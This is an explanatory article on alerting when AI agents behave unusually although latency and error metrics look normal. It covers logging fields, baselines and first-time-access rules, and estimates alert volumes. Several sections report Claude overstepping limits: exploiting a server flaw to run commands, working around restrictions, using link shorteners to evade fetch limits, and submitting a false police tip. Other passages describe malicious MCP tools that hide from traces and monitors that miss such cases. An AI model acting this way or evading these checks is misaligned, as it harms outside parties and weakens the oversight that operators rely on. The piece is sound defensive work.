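# Alerting on unusual AI agent behaviour when latency and error metrics look normal

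## What latency and error metrics leave out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as database queries, shell commands and APIs, which let one program make requests to another. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process invoices. A tool call is one request from an agent to a tool, including its arguments and the response. A session is all the steps an agent takes on one task, such as a support ticket, and a trace is the ordered, timestamped record of those steps.

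Engineers monitor running software through system metrics, mainly latency (how long a request takes), error rate (the share of requests that fail) and resource use (processor time, memory and, for agents, the cost of the model). When a metric crosses a limit, whoever is on duty gets an alert. This works well for a web shop, which is usually slow or returns errors when it breaks. But an agent chooses its own calls, and a call it should not have made may return quickly and without error. Alerting on agent behaviour means monitoring the calls themselves: what the agent reads, how often, in what order and with what content.

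Amazon Web Services (AWS) now recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour as well as its latency and error rate. Its guidance page, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, calls those two metrics "necessary but not sufficient" for agents and lists monitoring performance alone among the common mistakes. AWS gives no data to support this advice, and it sells the anomaly-detection service that the page recommends.

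### 200 support agents and a payroll table

Suppose a company runs 200 identical customer-support agents. In a nine-hour day, each handles about 50 tickets and makes about 180 data calls (20 an hour, or three to four per ticket). Together they handle 10,000 tickets and make 36,000 data calls a day. Each agent can read 60 tables in the company's database, but most of its calls go to eight of them, such as orders, deliveries and refunds. The 60 also include payroll, because an administrator gave the agents' account access to a whole group of tables at once. Nobody decided that support agents needed salary data.

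One afternoon an agent with a ticket about a late parcel reads a few rows of the payroll table. The database returns them in 40 milliseconds with a success status. Suppose also that an ordinary data call takes 20 to 200 milliseconds and that 1% of calls fail. The standard metrics then look like this:

| Metric | On an ordinary day | With the payroll read |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 20 to 200 ms per call | This call took 40 ms, near the fast end |
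| Error rate | 360 failures in 36,000 calls | 360 failures in 36,001 calls |
| Call volume | 36,000 calls | One more |
| Processor and memory use | Thousands of small reads | One more small read |
| Model cost | The text of 10,000 sessions | A few extra lines of text |

The successful 40-millisecond call improves the error rate. A latency limit tight enough to catch it would also catch many of the day's other calls. The call differs from the others in the name of the table, which none of these metrics includes.

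### Semantic anomalies

The payroll read is a semantic anomaly, which is a departure from an agent's usual behaviour in what it accesses, how often, in what order or with what content. The baseline for comparison is a description of usual behaviour learned from past records. An anomaly is not necessarily harmful, so somebody still has to find out whether it matters.

It is easy to run semantic anomalies together with faults, breaches of written policy, attacks and wrong answers. They often coincide, but each can occur alone, as these cases from the support company show:

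- A fault: the orders database goes down for ten minutes. The agents send their ordinary queries, the queries time out, and the agents correctly tell customers that order details are unavailable.
- A breach of policy: a company rule forbids opening a customer's record before the customer has proved who they are. Every agent has opened the record first, on every ticket, since the day it went live. Because the agents have always worked this way, their behaviour departs from nothing.
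- An attack: someone with a stolen customer password asks for a parcel to go to a new address. The agent checks the log-in as the rules require, changes the address and confirms the change.
- A wrong answer: the agent looks up the right order in the right table and tells the customer Thursday when the record has Tuesday.
- A semantic anomaly: a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and an agent opens the product-recall table for the first time to answer a question about it. The agent has permission, nobody is attacking anything, and the answer is correct.

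The payroll read could fall into more than one of these categories. It is a breach if the company's rules reserve salary data for the personnel department. It is an attack if a stranger hid an instruction in the text of the ticket and the agent followed it. An alert on the read doesn't establish either, which is one reason to keep the categories apart. AWS recommends separate queues for performance, behavioural and security anomalies because, it says, mixing them produces noise and slow responses.

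### From audit records to behaviour analytics

Security researchers had the idea of monitoring for unusual behaviour long before AI agents existed. The timeline in *A Historical Perspective* begins in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report that audit records, the logs of who did what on a computer, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype, the Intrusion Detection Expert System, which became the first application to combine statistical and rule-based techniques.

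Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (conference paper 1986, journal version 1987) set out the general scheme. A system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares each new audit record with the relevant profile, reports records that don't fit, and updates the profile as the user's habits change. The scheme relies on the hypothesis that people who exploit a system will use it abnormally, but it isn't tied to a particular machine or type of attack. The main alternative, misuse detection, compares activity with patterns of known attacks, so it is of little use against an attack that nobody has described yet.

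In the 2010s security vendors applied the same scheme to employees' accounts, profiling log-in hours, files opened and data downloaded, and called it user behaviour analytics. They soon extended it to machines and to accounts that software uses. An agent takes the user's place in this scheme.

### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the fuller accounts of agents doing things nobody asked for. It covers actions on real websites and servers, some of them on sites belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool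 for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in the tip form on the Philadelphia police's site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false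 homicide tip"*. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and established that it had never reached them.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing stored transcripts, which are traces in the sense used here. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the search began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which the models should have had no internet access, and later widened to any run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins, found none, and then turned to milder cases. The company has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

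As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often this happens. Rijo also gives no latency or error figures, so the case provides no evidence about whether system metrics looked normal at the time. It is still good evidence of how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

### The argument for behavioural alerts

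The argument for alerting on what agents do has four premises:

1. An agent can do harm through calls that succeed technically.
2. Harmful actions often differ from what the agent did before.
3. The agent's records capture the difference.
4. Someone can act on it in time.

If all four hold, alerts on unusual behaviour will catch some harm that system metrics miss. But if harm is rare, most of those alerts may still be false alarms.

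Harmful calls can succeed. A database checks whether an account has permission to read a table, but it can't check whether an agent needs salary data to deal with a late parcel. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) discusses a string of incidents at AI companies and makes a similar point, that an agent can cause trouble for a business by pursuing a legitimate goal in a way its developers did not foresee.

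The company should prevent the payroll read by withdrawing the agents' access to payroll, which takes less work than any alert and works every time. But it cannot limit the agents to the eight busy tables, because some of the other 52, like the recall table, are useless for months and then suddenly necessary. Alerts are for permissions that somebody needs occasionally and for those that nobody has thought to remove.

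Some misbehaviour does show in latency, errors or cost. An agent that tries one forbidden table after another causes repeated permission errors. An agent stuck in a loop increases the model bill and may slow the database for everyone else. TechTarget reports a scenario from Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, a DevOps engineer, in which an agent tries to restore an unhealthy service and makes things worse with repeated fixes. Ordinary monitoring would pick up the failed restarts and slow responses. Anthropic's cases may also be partly visible in these metrics. The company describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Restrictions often return error codes. In the support company, though, a single refusal would raise the day's failures from 360 to 361, which no sensible limit on the error rate would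 catch.

Whether the records capture the difference depends on how the company builds its logging. If the log keeps only the duration and status of each call, the payroll read appears only as "40 ms, success" and there is nothing to compare. Even complete records help only if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three break-ins into outside systems. That scan, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. The evidence had been in storage for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts.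 A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Timing is harder, because a 40-millisecond read is over before any alert can reach a person. Someone can still prevent the next step, in which the agent pastes a salary into its reply to the customer or returns to the payroll table on another ticket. When the agent takes a single irreversible action, such as sending a form, an alert can only shorten the delay before someone can respond. That can still help, since a same-day alert would have let Anthropic warn the Philadelphia police in July.

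Stopping an action requires a check that runs before the tool call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks flagged actions at that point, ends the task and alerts a human. It flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, so it might well miss a form submitted on a site the model had permission to visit. According to Rijo, Anthropic's newer tooling blocked every case in the October report. However, the company already knew about those cases, and a monitor is useful mostly for catching unknown ones.

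The weakest premise of alerting on unusual behaviour is that harmful actions differ from past behaviour. Denning's scheme relied on the same hypothesis, and it is the one premise that a company cannot strengthen with better logs or faster responses. The customer with the stolen password and the identity rule that every agent breaks on every ticket both involve harm or the risk of it, but neither departs from past behaviour. Identical agents make the problem worse, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all 200, and a flaw that was there from the start will look normal.

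The premise also fails for agents with no settled habits. The Claude model that wrote to the Philadelphia police had instructions to work on random web pages. Almost every site it visited must have been new to it, so an alert on new sites would have gone off constantly. If anything about that session was unusual, it was the content of the form. By contrast, support agents that do most of their work in eight tables are close to the best case for behavioural alerts.

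## Recording an agent's actions and defining its normal behaviour

An alert on the payroll read needs a record that names the payroll table. It also needs enough context for somebody to decide, perhaps an hour later, whether the agent had a good reason to read it. Nine fields cover most of this:

| Field | Value for the payroll read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 | Putting calls in order and counting them per hour |
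| Agent identity | support-117 | Finding the agent and stopping it |
| Agent version | Model version, instructions no. 41, tool list no. 12 | Telling an upgrade from a change in behaviour |
| User it acts for | The customer who wrote the ticket | Checking whose data the agent should be reading |
| Session | Ticket 88213 | Comparing the call with the task |
| Tool | run_sql | Separating database queries from emails and refunds |
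| Data source | payroll | Noticing access to something new |
| Operation | Read | Separating reads from changes and deletions |
| Rows returned | 4 | Separating a glance from a bulk copy |

The recorded version has to cover everything that can change how the agent behaves. A company that records only the model's name will miss edits to the agent's instructions, and such an edit can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new model does.

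*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 49% of organisations can audit all of their agents' actions, although 70% allow agents to act before a human approves the step.

### Four places to record

A company can collect these fields at several points between the agent and the data:

| Recording point | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace, which the agent's own software writes | The task, each tool call with its arguments and response, the final answer | Whatever a tool or script does once the call has started |
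| Tool gateway, a server that passes calls from agents to tools | Every call that goes through it, with an identity the gateway has checked | Calls that bypass it, and whatever happens inside a tool |
| Database audit log | Every query that reaches the database, from any program | The task, everything outside the database and, if agents share an account, the agent |
| Network capture | Connections between machines, including those a tool opens by itself | Encrypted content, unless the company decrypts it, and actions within one machine |

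An agent that can run shell commands might write a short script that reads 500 customers' records. The trace may contain only one command, while the database log contains 500 queries but no information about the ticket the agent was working on. Without the ticket, nobody can judge whether the agent needed all 500 records. The company therefore needs at least a trace or gateway log to show the purpose of a call and a database log to show its effect. Both should include the session number so that an investigator can match them.

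An agent with access to files on its own machine could also alter a trace stored there, deliberately or by accident. Sending a copy to a server where the agent cannot write solves this. A gateway can also refuse a call before it reaches the tool.

### The clock tool

Some activity appears only in network records. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent for the local time in Kolkata to schedule a call. The agent used a tool named get_current_time, which returned the correct answer. Before the tool answered, malicious code inside it exchanged dozens of messages with a device on the internal network to copy the device's configuration, using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. The agent trace would show only the user's question, the tool call and the correct time.

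The researchers planted the code themselves to test detectors. They took tools from 139 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and added 29 kinds of attack to the tools' code. This produced 24,756 malicious versions, each with the same name, description and output as the original tool.

The language models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 judged the tools from agent traces alone and did no better than chance, which is 0.5. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious tools caught and the share of harmless tools passed, was 0.502 and 0.501 respectively. This result follows from how Yuan and colleagues built the attacks, which was to make the traces look the same. It shows that such an attack can go undetected in a trace, but it doesn't measure how many real tools contain one.

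Network records contain the evidence, but a detector can misread it. GPT-4.1 received the network record of the clock session, including the SNMP messages, and classified the session as harmless because the user had asked for the time and got it. Newer models made the opposite mistake, with GPT-6 Astra flagging 28.4% of harmless tools and Claude Opus 5 flagging 26.5%. They did so mainly because they mistook ARP requests for a search for targets. Machines on a local network constantly send these requests to find each other's addresses. ShieldNet, a small model that the researchers trained on harmless and malicious traffic, flagged only 2.2% of harmless tools and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.987. Yuan and colleagues say it did better because it had learned what normal agent traffic contains.

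This performance depends on decrypting the traffic. Without decryption, ShieldNet flagged about 90% of harmless tools, because an agent's ordinary encrypted calls to its model look much like stolen data being sent out of the company. A company that wants useful network records therefore has to decrypt what its agents send, including customers' details, and then protect the decrypted records.

Network capture also misses purely local actions, such as deleting a file, and the activity of tools that run on someone else's server. Yuan and colleagues tested only attacks that run as soon as the agent calls the tool. In the clock session, the message with the answer came about 15 seconds after the model requested the time. That is very slow for a clock, so a latency limit set for this one tool might have caught the attack. But an attacker could avoid the limit by returning the time first and contacting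 the device afterwards.

For the support company, the database log is enough to catch the payroll read. Network capture is worth adding mainly on machines that run tools from outside suppliers.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents and databases

Companies seldom want to invent names for all these fields, and can instead use those defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Many monitoring products accept its format. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a tool call or a database query. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions specify a name for each field in a span, so that software from different suppliers can produce comparable records.

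The conventions for agents are less settled than those for databases. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client spans* has the status "Stable", but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", which means that names and structure can still change. OpenTelemetry has since moved the agent fields to a separate repository, which was also still in development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models.

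The changes have been frequent. The version history compiled by the database company Greptime (2026) includes these:

- Version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's supplier, gen_ai.system, with gen_ai.provider.name.
- Version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls.
- Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP.
- Version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the name of a tool-call span.

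A renamed field can disable an alert without causing any error. A rule that looks for the old name matches nothing after the upgrade, and the lack of alerts looks like a lack of problems. OpenTelemetry tries to limit the damage by telling software that uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old output by default and offer the new version as a setting. As a result, two agents in the same company can record the same kind of call under different names. It is safer to translate both sets of names into the company's own nine fields and write the alert rules against those.

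The conventions already cover much of what an alert needs. They include fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, for the tool, and for the conversation, which corresponds to a session. Some products fill in these fields automatically. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sets the conversation identifier, the model and the tool name, according to the monitoring company Honeycomb.

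However, capturing content is optional, as TrueFoundry notes, and for good reason, since prompts and queries often include personal data. With content capture off, a trace may record that the agent ran its SQL tool but omit the SQL. The payroll read would then look the same as an order lookup.

### From a query to a list of tables

When an agent writes its own SQL, the language of most databases, the data source is somewhere in the text of the query. A support agent working on a late parcel might send this:

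```sql
WITH recent AS (
  SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 48213
)
SELECT r.order_id, r.status, d.due_date
FROM recent r
JOIN deliveries d ON d.order_id = r.order_id;
```

Software can turn it into a list of tables in four steps:

1. Parse the text into a tree that represents the structure of the query.
2. Collect every name that follows FROM or JOIN, including names inside nested queries. Here these are orders, recent and deliveries.
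3. Discard names that the query defines for itself. "Recent" is a temporary result, so this leaves orders and deliveries.
4. Look up the remaining names in the database's catalogue, which lists its tables and views, and replace each view with the tables behind it.

A plain text search would skip the third step and report the temporary name "recent" as a new table. An agent can invent a different temporary name in every query, so first-time alerts based on text searches would soon become useless.

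The query above joins two tables and returns one set of rows, so the row count applies to the whole query, not to each table. The count can also be much smaller than the number of rows read. For example, a request for the average salary reads the whole payroll table but returns a single row.

Views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables, are harder to log. For example, a view called staff_directory might take names from an employees table and departments from a payroll table. An agent that uses it to look up a colleague's department to forward a ticket reads payroll without seeing a salary. If the log records only the tables behind the view, this harmless lookup sets off a payroll alert. If it records only the view's name, somebody can add a salary column to staff_directory and the log will look the same. Recording the view, the tables and the columns avoids both problems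 but makes the log longer.

An agent can run a stored procedure, which is a program kept inside the database, with a command such as "CALL GetCustomer(48213)". The query text may then contain no table names. OpenTelemetry has a field for the procedure's name, so a baseline can treat the procedure itself as a data source. This works until somebody edits the procedure, because an edit can change which tables it uses without changing its name. A procedure can also assemble new queries as it runs, so even reading its code may not produce a full list of tables.

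An alert on first-time access to a table can't rely on OpenTelemetry's stable field for the table name, which may be empty for the free-form queries that agents write. Under the convention, software should not extract the name from the query text if the database allows queries over several tables, as nearly every SQL database does. This rule makes sense for measuring speed, because filing a two-table query under one table would distort the figures for both. For the alert, the company has to parse the query text itself or take the table names from the audit log. The log is the better source if the database can list the tables it actually used, because the database has to resolve every view before it can run the query.

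Either way, the company can often remove customer numbers and other values from the stored text. The table names remain, so the payroll read is still visible, but the company can no longer check whether the agent read the right customer's order.

### Attributing a call to an agent and a person

All 200 support agents use the same database account, so the audit log records their 36,000 calls a day under one user. The log shows that this user read payroll at 14:32:07. To find out which agent did it, an investigator has to match the time against the agents' traces. Together the agents make slightly more than one call a second, and the clocks on different machines may differ by more than the time between calls, so several agents' traces could match.

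The simplest remedy is a separate account for each agent. The alternative is to send the session number with each query, which OpenTelemetry's database conventions call "context propagation". Honeycomb recommends the same for tools in general. If a tool accepts the conversation identifier and produces its own spans, the company can follow what happens inside the call.

Attributing an action requires knowing both which agent took it and whom the agent was acting for. TinyFish, in a newsletter about the OpenTelemetry conventions, points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but omit who authorised it to act and under what constraints. The company running the agent has to add that information itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, writes that investigators may need the agent's original assignment and the name of the person whose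 permissions it used, so that they can check whether the action served the assignment.

Agents that run under a person's own credentials are the most difficult case. An employee who starts a coding agent on a laptop usually gives it their own access rights, so the database logs both under the employee's name. If a personnel officer reads payroll every day, and an agent using the officer's log-in reads it during an unrelated task, the account's activity looks normal. Conversely, an agent that works through the night will make the officer look suspicious. The agent's actions also enter the officer's baseline, which gradually comes to combine the behaviour of both.

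Teams often seem unable to tell whether an AI agent took an action. Pico's post, *68% of Teams Can't Tell If That Action Was an AI Agent*, cites the figure in its title from a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The post is a second-hand source and weak evidence for an exact percentage.

Working out afterwards which actions came from an agent is unreliable. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to detect unapproved agents on a Windows computer. They ran 12 artificial agents and some harmless programs, including "behavioural twins", which are the same programs as the agents but connected to a non-AI service. Two detection rules that relied on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

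Even so, it noticed an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three. For some services it had one to five minutes to make the identification before Windows discarded the record of the service's name. The test used one workstation, and Canale and Soulis consider it too small to rank detectors, but it still gives a good reason to record identity at the moment of the call. Pogorelec quotes a software company's security chief on an even shorter case, in which AI activity lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case a team may have the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

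### Choosing a baseline

With good records, the company can start to define normal behaviour, but many security teams have not managed to do this. In November 2026 Abnormal AI, a security firm that sells behaviour-based detection, published a survey of security professionals. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of them said they could not establish safe baselines for agents' activity. Pogorelec adds that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at it, leaving roughly one in seven in between.

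Such a sharp split may mean that respondents had different agents in mind. Normal behaviour is far easier to define for a support-desk agent than for a coding assistant that does something new every day. Other answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people, yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, against 76.2% for user sign-ins. Respondents were judging their own teams in a survey by a company with a product to sell, so their answers are better evidence of uncertainty than of how many baselines work.

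Defining a baseline involves four main choices: whose records to include, how far back they reach (the window), how long the company collects them before turning on alerts (the learning period), and how the influence of older records fades (forgetting).

The first choice is the most important for identical agents. AWS recommends a baseline for each agent, though "agent" there could mean a whole application as easily as one of its 200 copies. The difference is large. Take a table that agents need on one ticket in 10,000. In 28 days a single support agent handles 1,400 tickets, so it should need the table 0.14 times on average, and the probability that it has used the table at least once is

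1 − e^(−0.14) ≈ 13%.

After four weeks, about 87% of the agents would have no record of using a legitimate table. Which agents have used it depends only on which tickets they happened to get. If the company pools the records of all 200 agents, it has 280,000 tickets and about 28 uses of the table.

Agents with the same job form a peer group, and their records can be pooled in this way. Pooling gives a fuller baseline in less time, and peers' records can also suppress alerts on tables that are new to only one agent. But the agents must really have the same job. If 20 of the 200 agents handle corporate customers and read a contracts table all day, pooling makes reading that table look normal for the other 180 too.

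A separate baseline for each task type can be more precise than a single baseline for all tasks. An agent handling a ticket about a late parcel needs data on orders and deliveries, so a read of the refunds table stands out, although it would be routine on a refund ticket. However, each baseline has less data behind it. If the agent handles 10,000 tickets a day, a type that accounts for one ticket in 1,000 gets only ten a day. If the agent assigns the type based on the customer's message, a malicious customer can also influence which baseline applies.

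A separate baseline for each version of an agent is useful after an upgrade because it avoids mixing the old model's behaviour with the new one's. But each new baseline starts with no data, so a company that edits its agents' instructions every week would never finish building one.

### Windows and forgetting

For agents, AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data to set a baseline, then updating it over a rolling window of a week for agents under active development and a month or longer for stable ones. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs API calls, has a feature called Insights that looks for unusual call and error rates. According to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*, Insights builds its baseline from the past 28 days and recalculates it every day.

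AWS gives no reasons for these numbers, but 28 days is a convenient baseline because it contains exactly four of each weekday, so no weekday is over-represented.

Four weeks is enough to learn a call rate, since one support agent makes about 5,000 data calls in that time. A list of the tables it uses takes much longer to build, because some are needed only a few times a year. The company could learn rates from 28 days of data and keep, for each of the 60 tables, the date of the last legitimate use for a year or more. Storing these dates takes almost no space, and it lets an alert show "last used 11 months ago", which is more helpful to an investigator than "new".

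Old records can drop out of the baseline suddenly or lose weight gradually. With a 28-day window, a record counts in full for 28 days and then not at all. With gradual weighting, a record's weight might halve every 30 days, so a call from 90 days ago counts an eighth as much as one made today. Gradual weighting suits rates because it avoids the jump in the baseline when an unusual day drops out of a fixed window.

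No single length of history works as a baseline for everyone. Pogorelec reports a healthcare security leader's example of an authorised person who might use a system several times in three months and then not return for six months or a year. With a short history, every return would look suspicious, but with a long one, access would still look normal years after the person's job had changed.

### Five cases that test a baseline

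A new agent has no history, but if it joins 200 others with the same job, it can use their baseline from its first day. If the job itself is new and the learning period is two to four weeks, 200 agents will handle between 140,000 and 280,000 tickets before the alerts start. The company can cover part of that gap with rules that need no history, such as an alert on any read of payroll, and with a list of expected tables from whoever designed the agents. Agents that exist for a single job, like the 30-second one, never build up a history of their own, so the baseline has to be set for each type of job.

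A model upgrade changes every agent at once. The new model may check the order twice where the old one checked it once, so all 200 agents exceed their usual rate on the same morning. AWS recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, which would help operators identify the upgrade as the likely cause but would not establish that the change is harmless.

Upgrading ten agents first lets the company compare them with the 190 that still run the old model. If a storm delays thousands of parcels in the same week, both groups will read the deliveries table more often, so the storm can't explain a difference between them. The company can keep its list of expected tables, because the job needs the same data as before, and relearn the call rates, which depend more on the model.

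Behaviour also shifts without any upgrade. AWS distinguishes three kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the one caused by the storm. Concept drift is a change in the right response to the same input, such as when a refund policy changes. Performance drift is a decline in the quality of the agent's work. These need different remedies, and retraining an agent because of a storm, for example, would waste time.

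A new tool produces a burst of unfamiliar calls. The company knows the release date, so it can suppress the alert on the tool's name, as long as it keeps monitoring which data the tool accesses. Detectors may also do slightly worse on unfamiliar tools. ShieldNet's false-positive rate was 2.6% on kinds of server absent from its training, compared with 2.0% on familiar kinds.

The new tool may also replace other calls, which is harder to notice. Suppose it fetches a customer's whole history through one stored procedure, and the normal rate falls from 20 data calls an hour to 10. An agent that makes 20 is now working at twice the normal rate, but it would look average against a baseline from before the release. Several tables may also disappear from the records, because the agents now read them inside the procedure.

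A 28-day window is usually too short to include a month-end job's previous run. Suppose the agents reconcile refunds on the last day of each month and read a ledger table that they otherwise never use. In every month except February, the previous run was 30 or 31 days earlier, just outside the window. Keeping a longer history fixes this for the list of tables. For call rates, the company should compare the job with earlier month-ends, though it will have only 12 of them after a year. It could also exempt the job from alerts, but the exemption should cover only that job's sessions and tables, because a broader one could let someone steal data at month-end without triggering an alert.

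The hardest case is harmful behaviour that was already present when the company was learning the baseline. If one agent reads payroll once during the learning period, a pooled list of known tables will include payroll for all 200 agents. The company can make this less likely by adding a table only after five different agents have used it on five different days. This rule excludes an isolated read but causes a few extra alerts on legitimate tables. It doesn't help with a flaw that all the agents share. If a mistake in their instructions makes them read payroll on one ticket in 1,000, or ten times a day, payroll will probably be added to the list on the fifth day.

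Forgetting doesn't help either, because each new read renews the old one. Rolling updates can also absorb harm that grows slowly. An agent whose call rate rises by 5% a week never looks very different from the week before, but after 26 weeks it has gone from 20 calls an hour to 71. AWS is right that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, so the company has to keep updating it. But it can also keep a copy of the original and have somebody compare the two every few months.

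The best protection for the data-source baseline is to have someone who knows the job read it before the alerts go live. The list has at most 60 names, so the reviewer would probably ask why payroll was on it. This review works less well for call rates, because few people know offhand whether a support agent should make 20 or 40 data calls an hour.

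## First-time access to a data source

To catch the payroll read, an alert on first-time access would need only three of the nine recorded fields: the time, the agent's identity and the data source. When an agent uses a data source, the system searches the last W days of records for an earlier use of that source by the same agent, and raises an alert if it finds none. With W = 28, a table that the agent last read five weeks ago counts as new.

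### The rule in steps

A working version has five steps:

1. Turn each successful call into one entry per data source, so that a query joining orders and deliveries produces two entries.
2. During the learning period, store each pair with the date of its last use and raise no alerts.
3. From then on, look up every new entry. If the agent has used the source within the last W days, update the date and stop.
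4. If the pair is missing, or its last use was more than W days ago, raise an alert with the ticket number and the number of rows returned.
5. Store the new pair, so that the agent's next read of the same source updates the open alert instead of raising another.

Without the fifth step, an agent that reads the recall table 30 times in an afternoon would raise 30 alerts. But the step also adds the payroll pair to the list before anybody has looked at the alert. If an investigator decides the read was wrong, somebody has to delete the pair, or the agent's later payroll reads won't raise alerts.

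Several monitoring products include this rule. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes one that alerts when a user logs in to a machine and the two have not appeared together in the past 14 days, even if each is familiar separately. With agents and tables in place of users and machines, the main settings would be:

```json
{
  "query": "outcome: success",
  "new_terms_fields": ["agent_id", "data_source"],
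  "history_window_start": "now-28d",
  "interval": "5m"
}
```

This rule runs every five minutes, so the payroll read at 14:32:07 would raise an alert by about 14:37. Elastic allows combinations of up to three fields, and the type of operation is a good third field. An agent that had only read from the refunds table would then raise an alert the first time it deleted something from it.

Other products differ mainly in how long they store the values they have seen. Sumo Logic's *Write a First Seen Rule* requires at least seven days of data before the first alert and keeps entries for up to 90 days. Datadog's *New Value* drops a value after at most 30 days without use and alerts if it reappears. With that limit, the month-end read of the ledger table would trigger an alert in every month with 31 days.

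Microsoft offers a ready-made version for agents in Entra, its service for managing identities and log-ins. A detection called "unfamiliar resource access" marks an agent as risky when it targets resources it doesn't usually access. All of Entra's agent detections currently run offline, analysing records after the event, so they cannot stop the access. An administrator can set a policy that blocks risky agents afterwards.

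Entra monitors sign-ins, so it could detect an agent signing in to a payroll application for the first time. It would probably miss a first read of the payroll table inside a database that the agent uses all day. A reviewer can close an alert with "Confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity and would suit the recall table. "Dismiss risk" also closes the alert but still lets the system flag similar activity, which would suit a payroll read that somebody had approved once.

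### Estimating the number of alerts

The company can estimate the number of alerts from its existing records before it turns the rule on. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as part of their work on German ciphers. The Good–Turing formula is

P(the next access is to a new source) ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of accesses in the history and n₁ is the number of sources that appear in it exactly once.

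To see why, we can imagine that one of the n past accesses, picked at random, came last. It would have been new only if its source appears nowhere else in the history. That is true of exactly n₁ accesses, so the probability is n₁/n. If the next access is like the earlier ones, it has about the same probability of being new.

A support agent makes about 5,000 data accesses in 28 days. Suppose 12 tables appear exactly once in its records. The probability that its next access is to a table it hasn't used before is 12/5,000, or 0.24%. Alerting on every first-time access would then produce at most about 12 alerts over the next 5,000 accesses. For 200 agents, that is up to 2,400 alerts in 28 days, or 86 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take up to seven hours a day, and nearly all would turn out to be an agent reading an unusual table for a good reason.

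The figure of 12 is an upper estimate because a table is new only once. After the agent has read it, later reads raise no alert. In 1956 Good and Toulmin published a formula that allows for this. For a future period as long as the past one, the expected number of new sources is

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …,

where n₂ is the number of sources that appear twice, and so on. For a single further access, the general version reduces to the Good–Turing formula, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes.

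*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) traces the problem to the early 1940s. The naturalist Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The simple estimate is 118, but the alternating sum of the counts (118 − 74 + 44 − …) gives 75.

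If the support agent has 12 tables that appear once, four that appear twice and one that appears three times, the sum is 12 − 4 + 1 = 9. The eight busy tables, which have hundreds of reads each, are better left out because each would add or subtract 1 depending only on whether its read count is odd or even.

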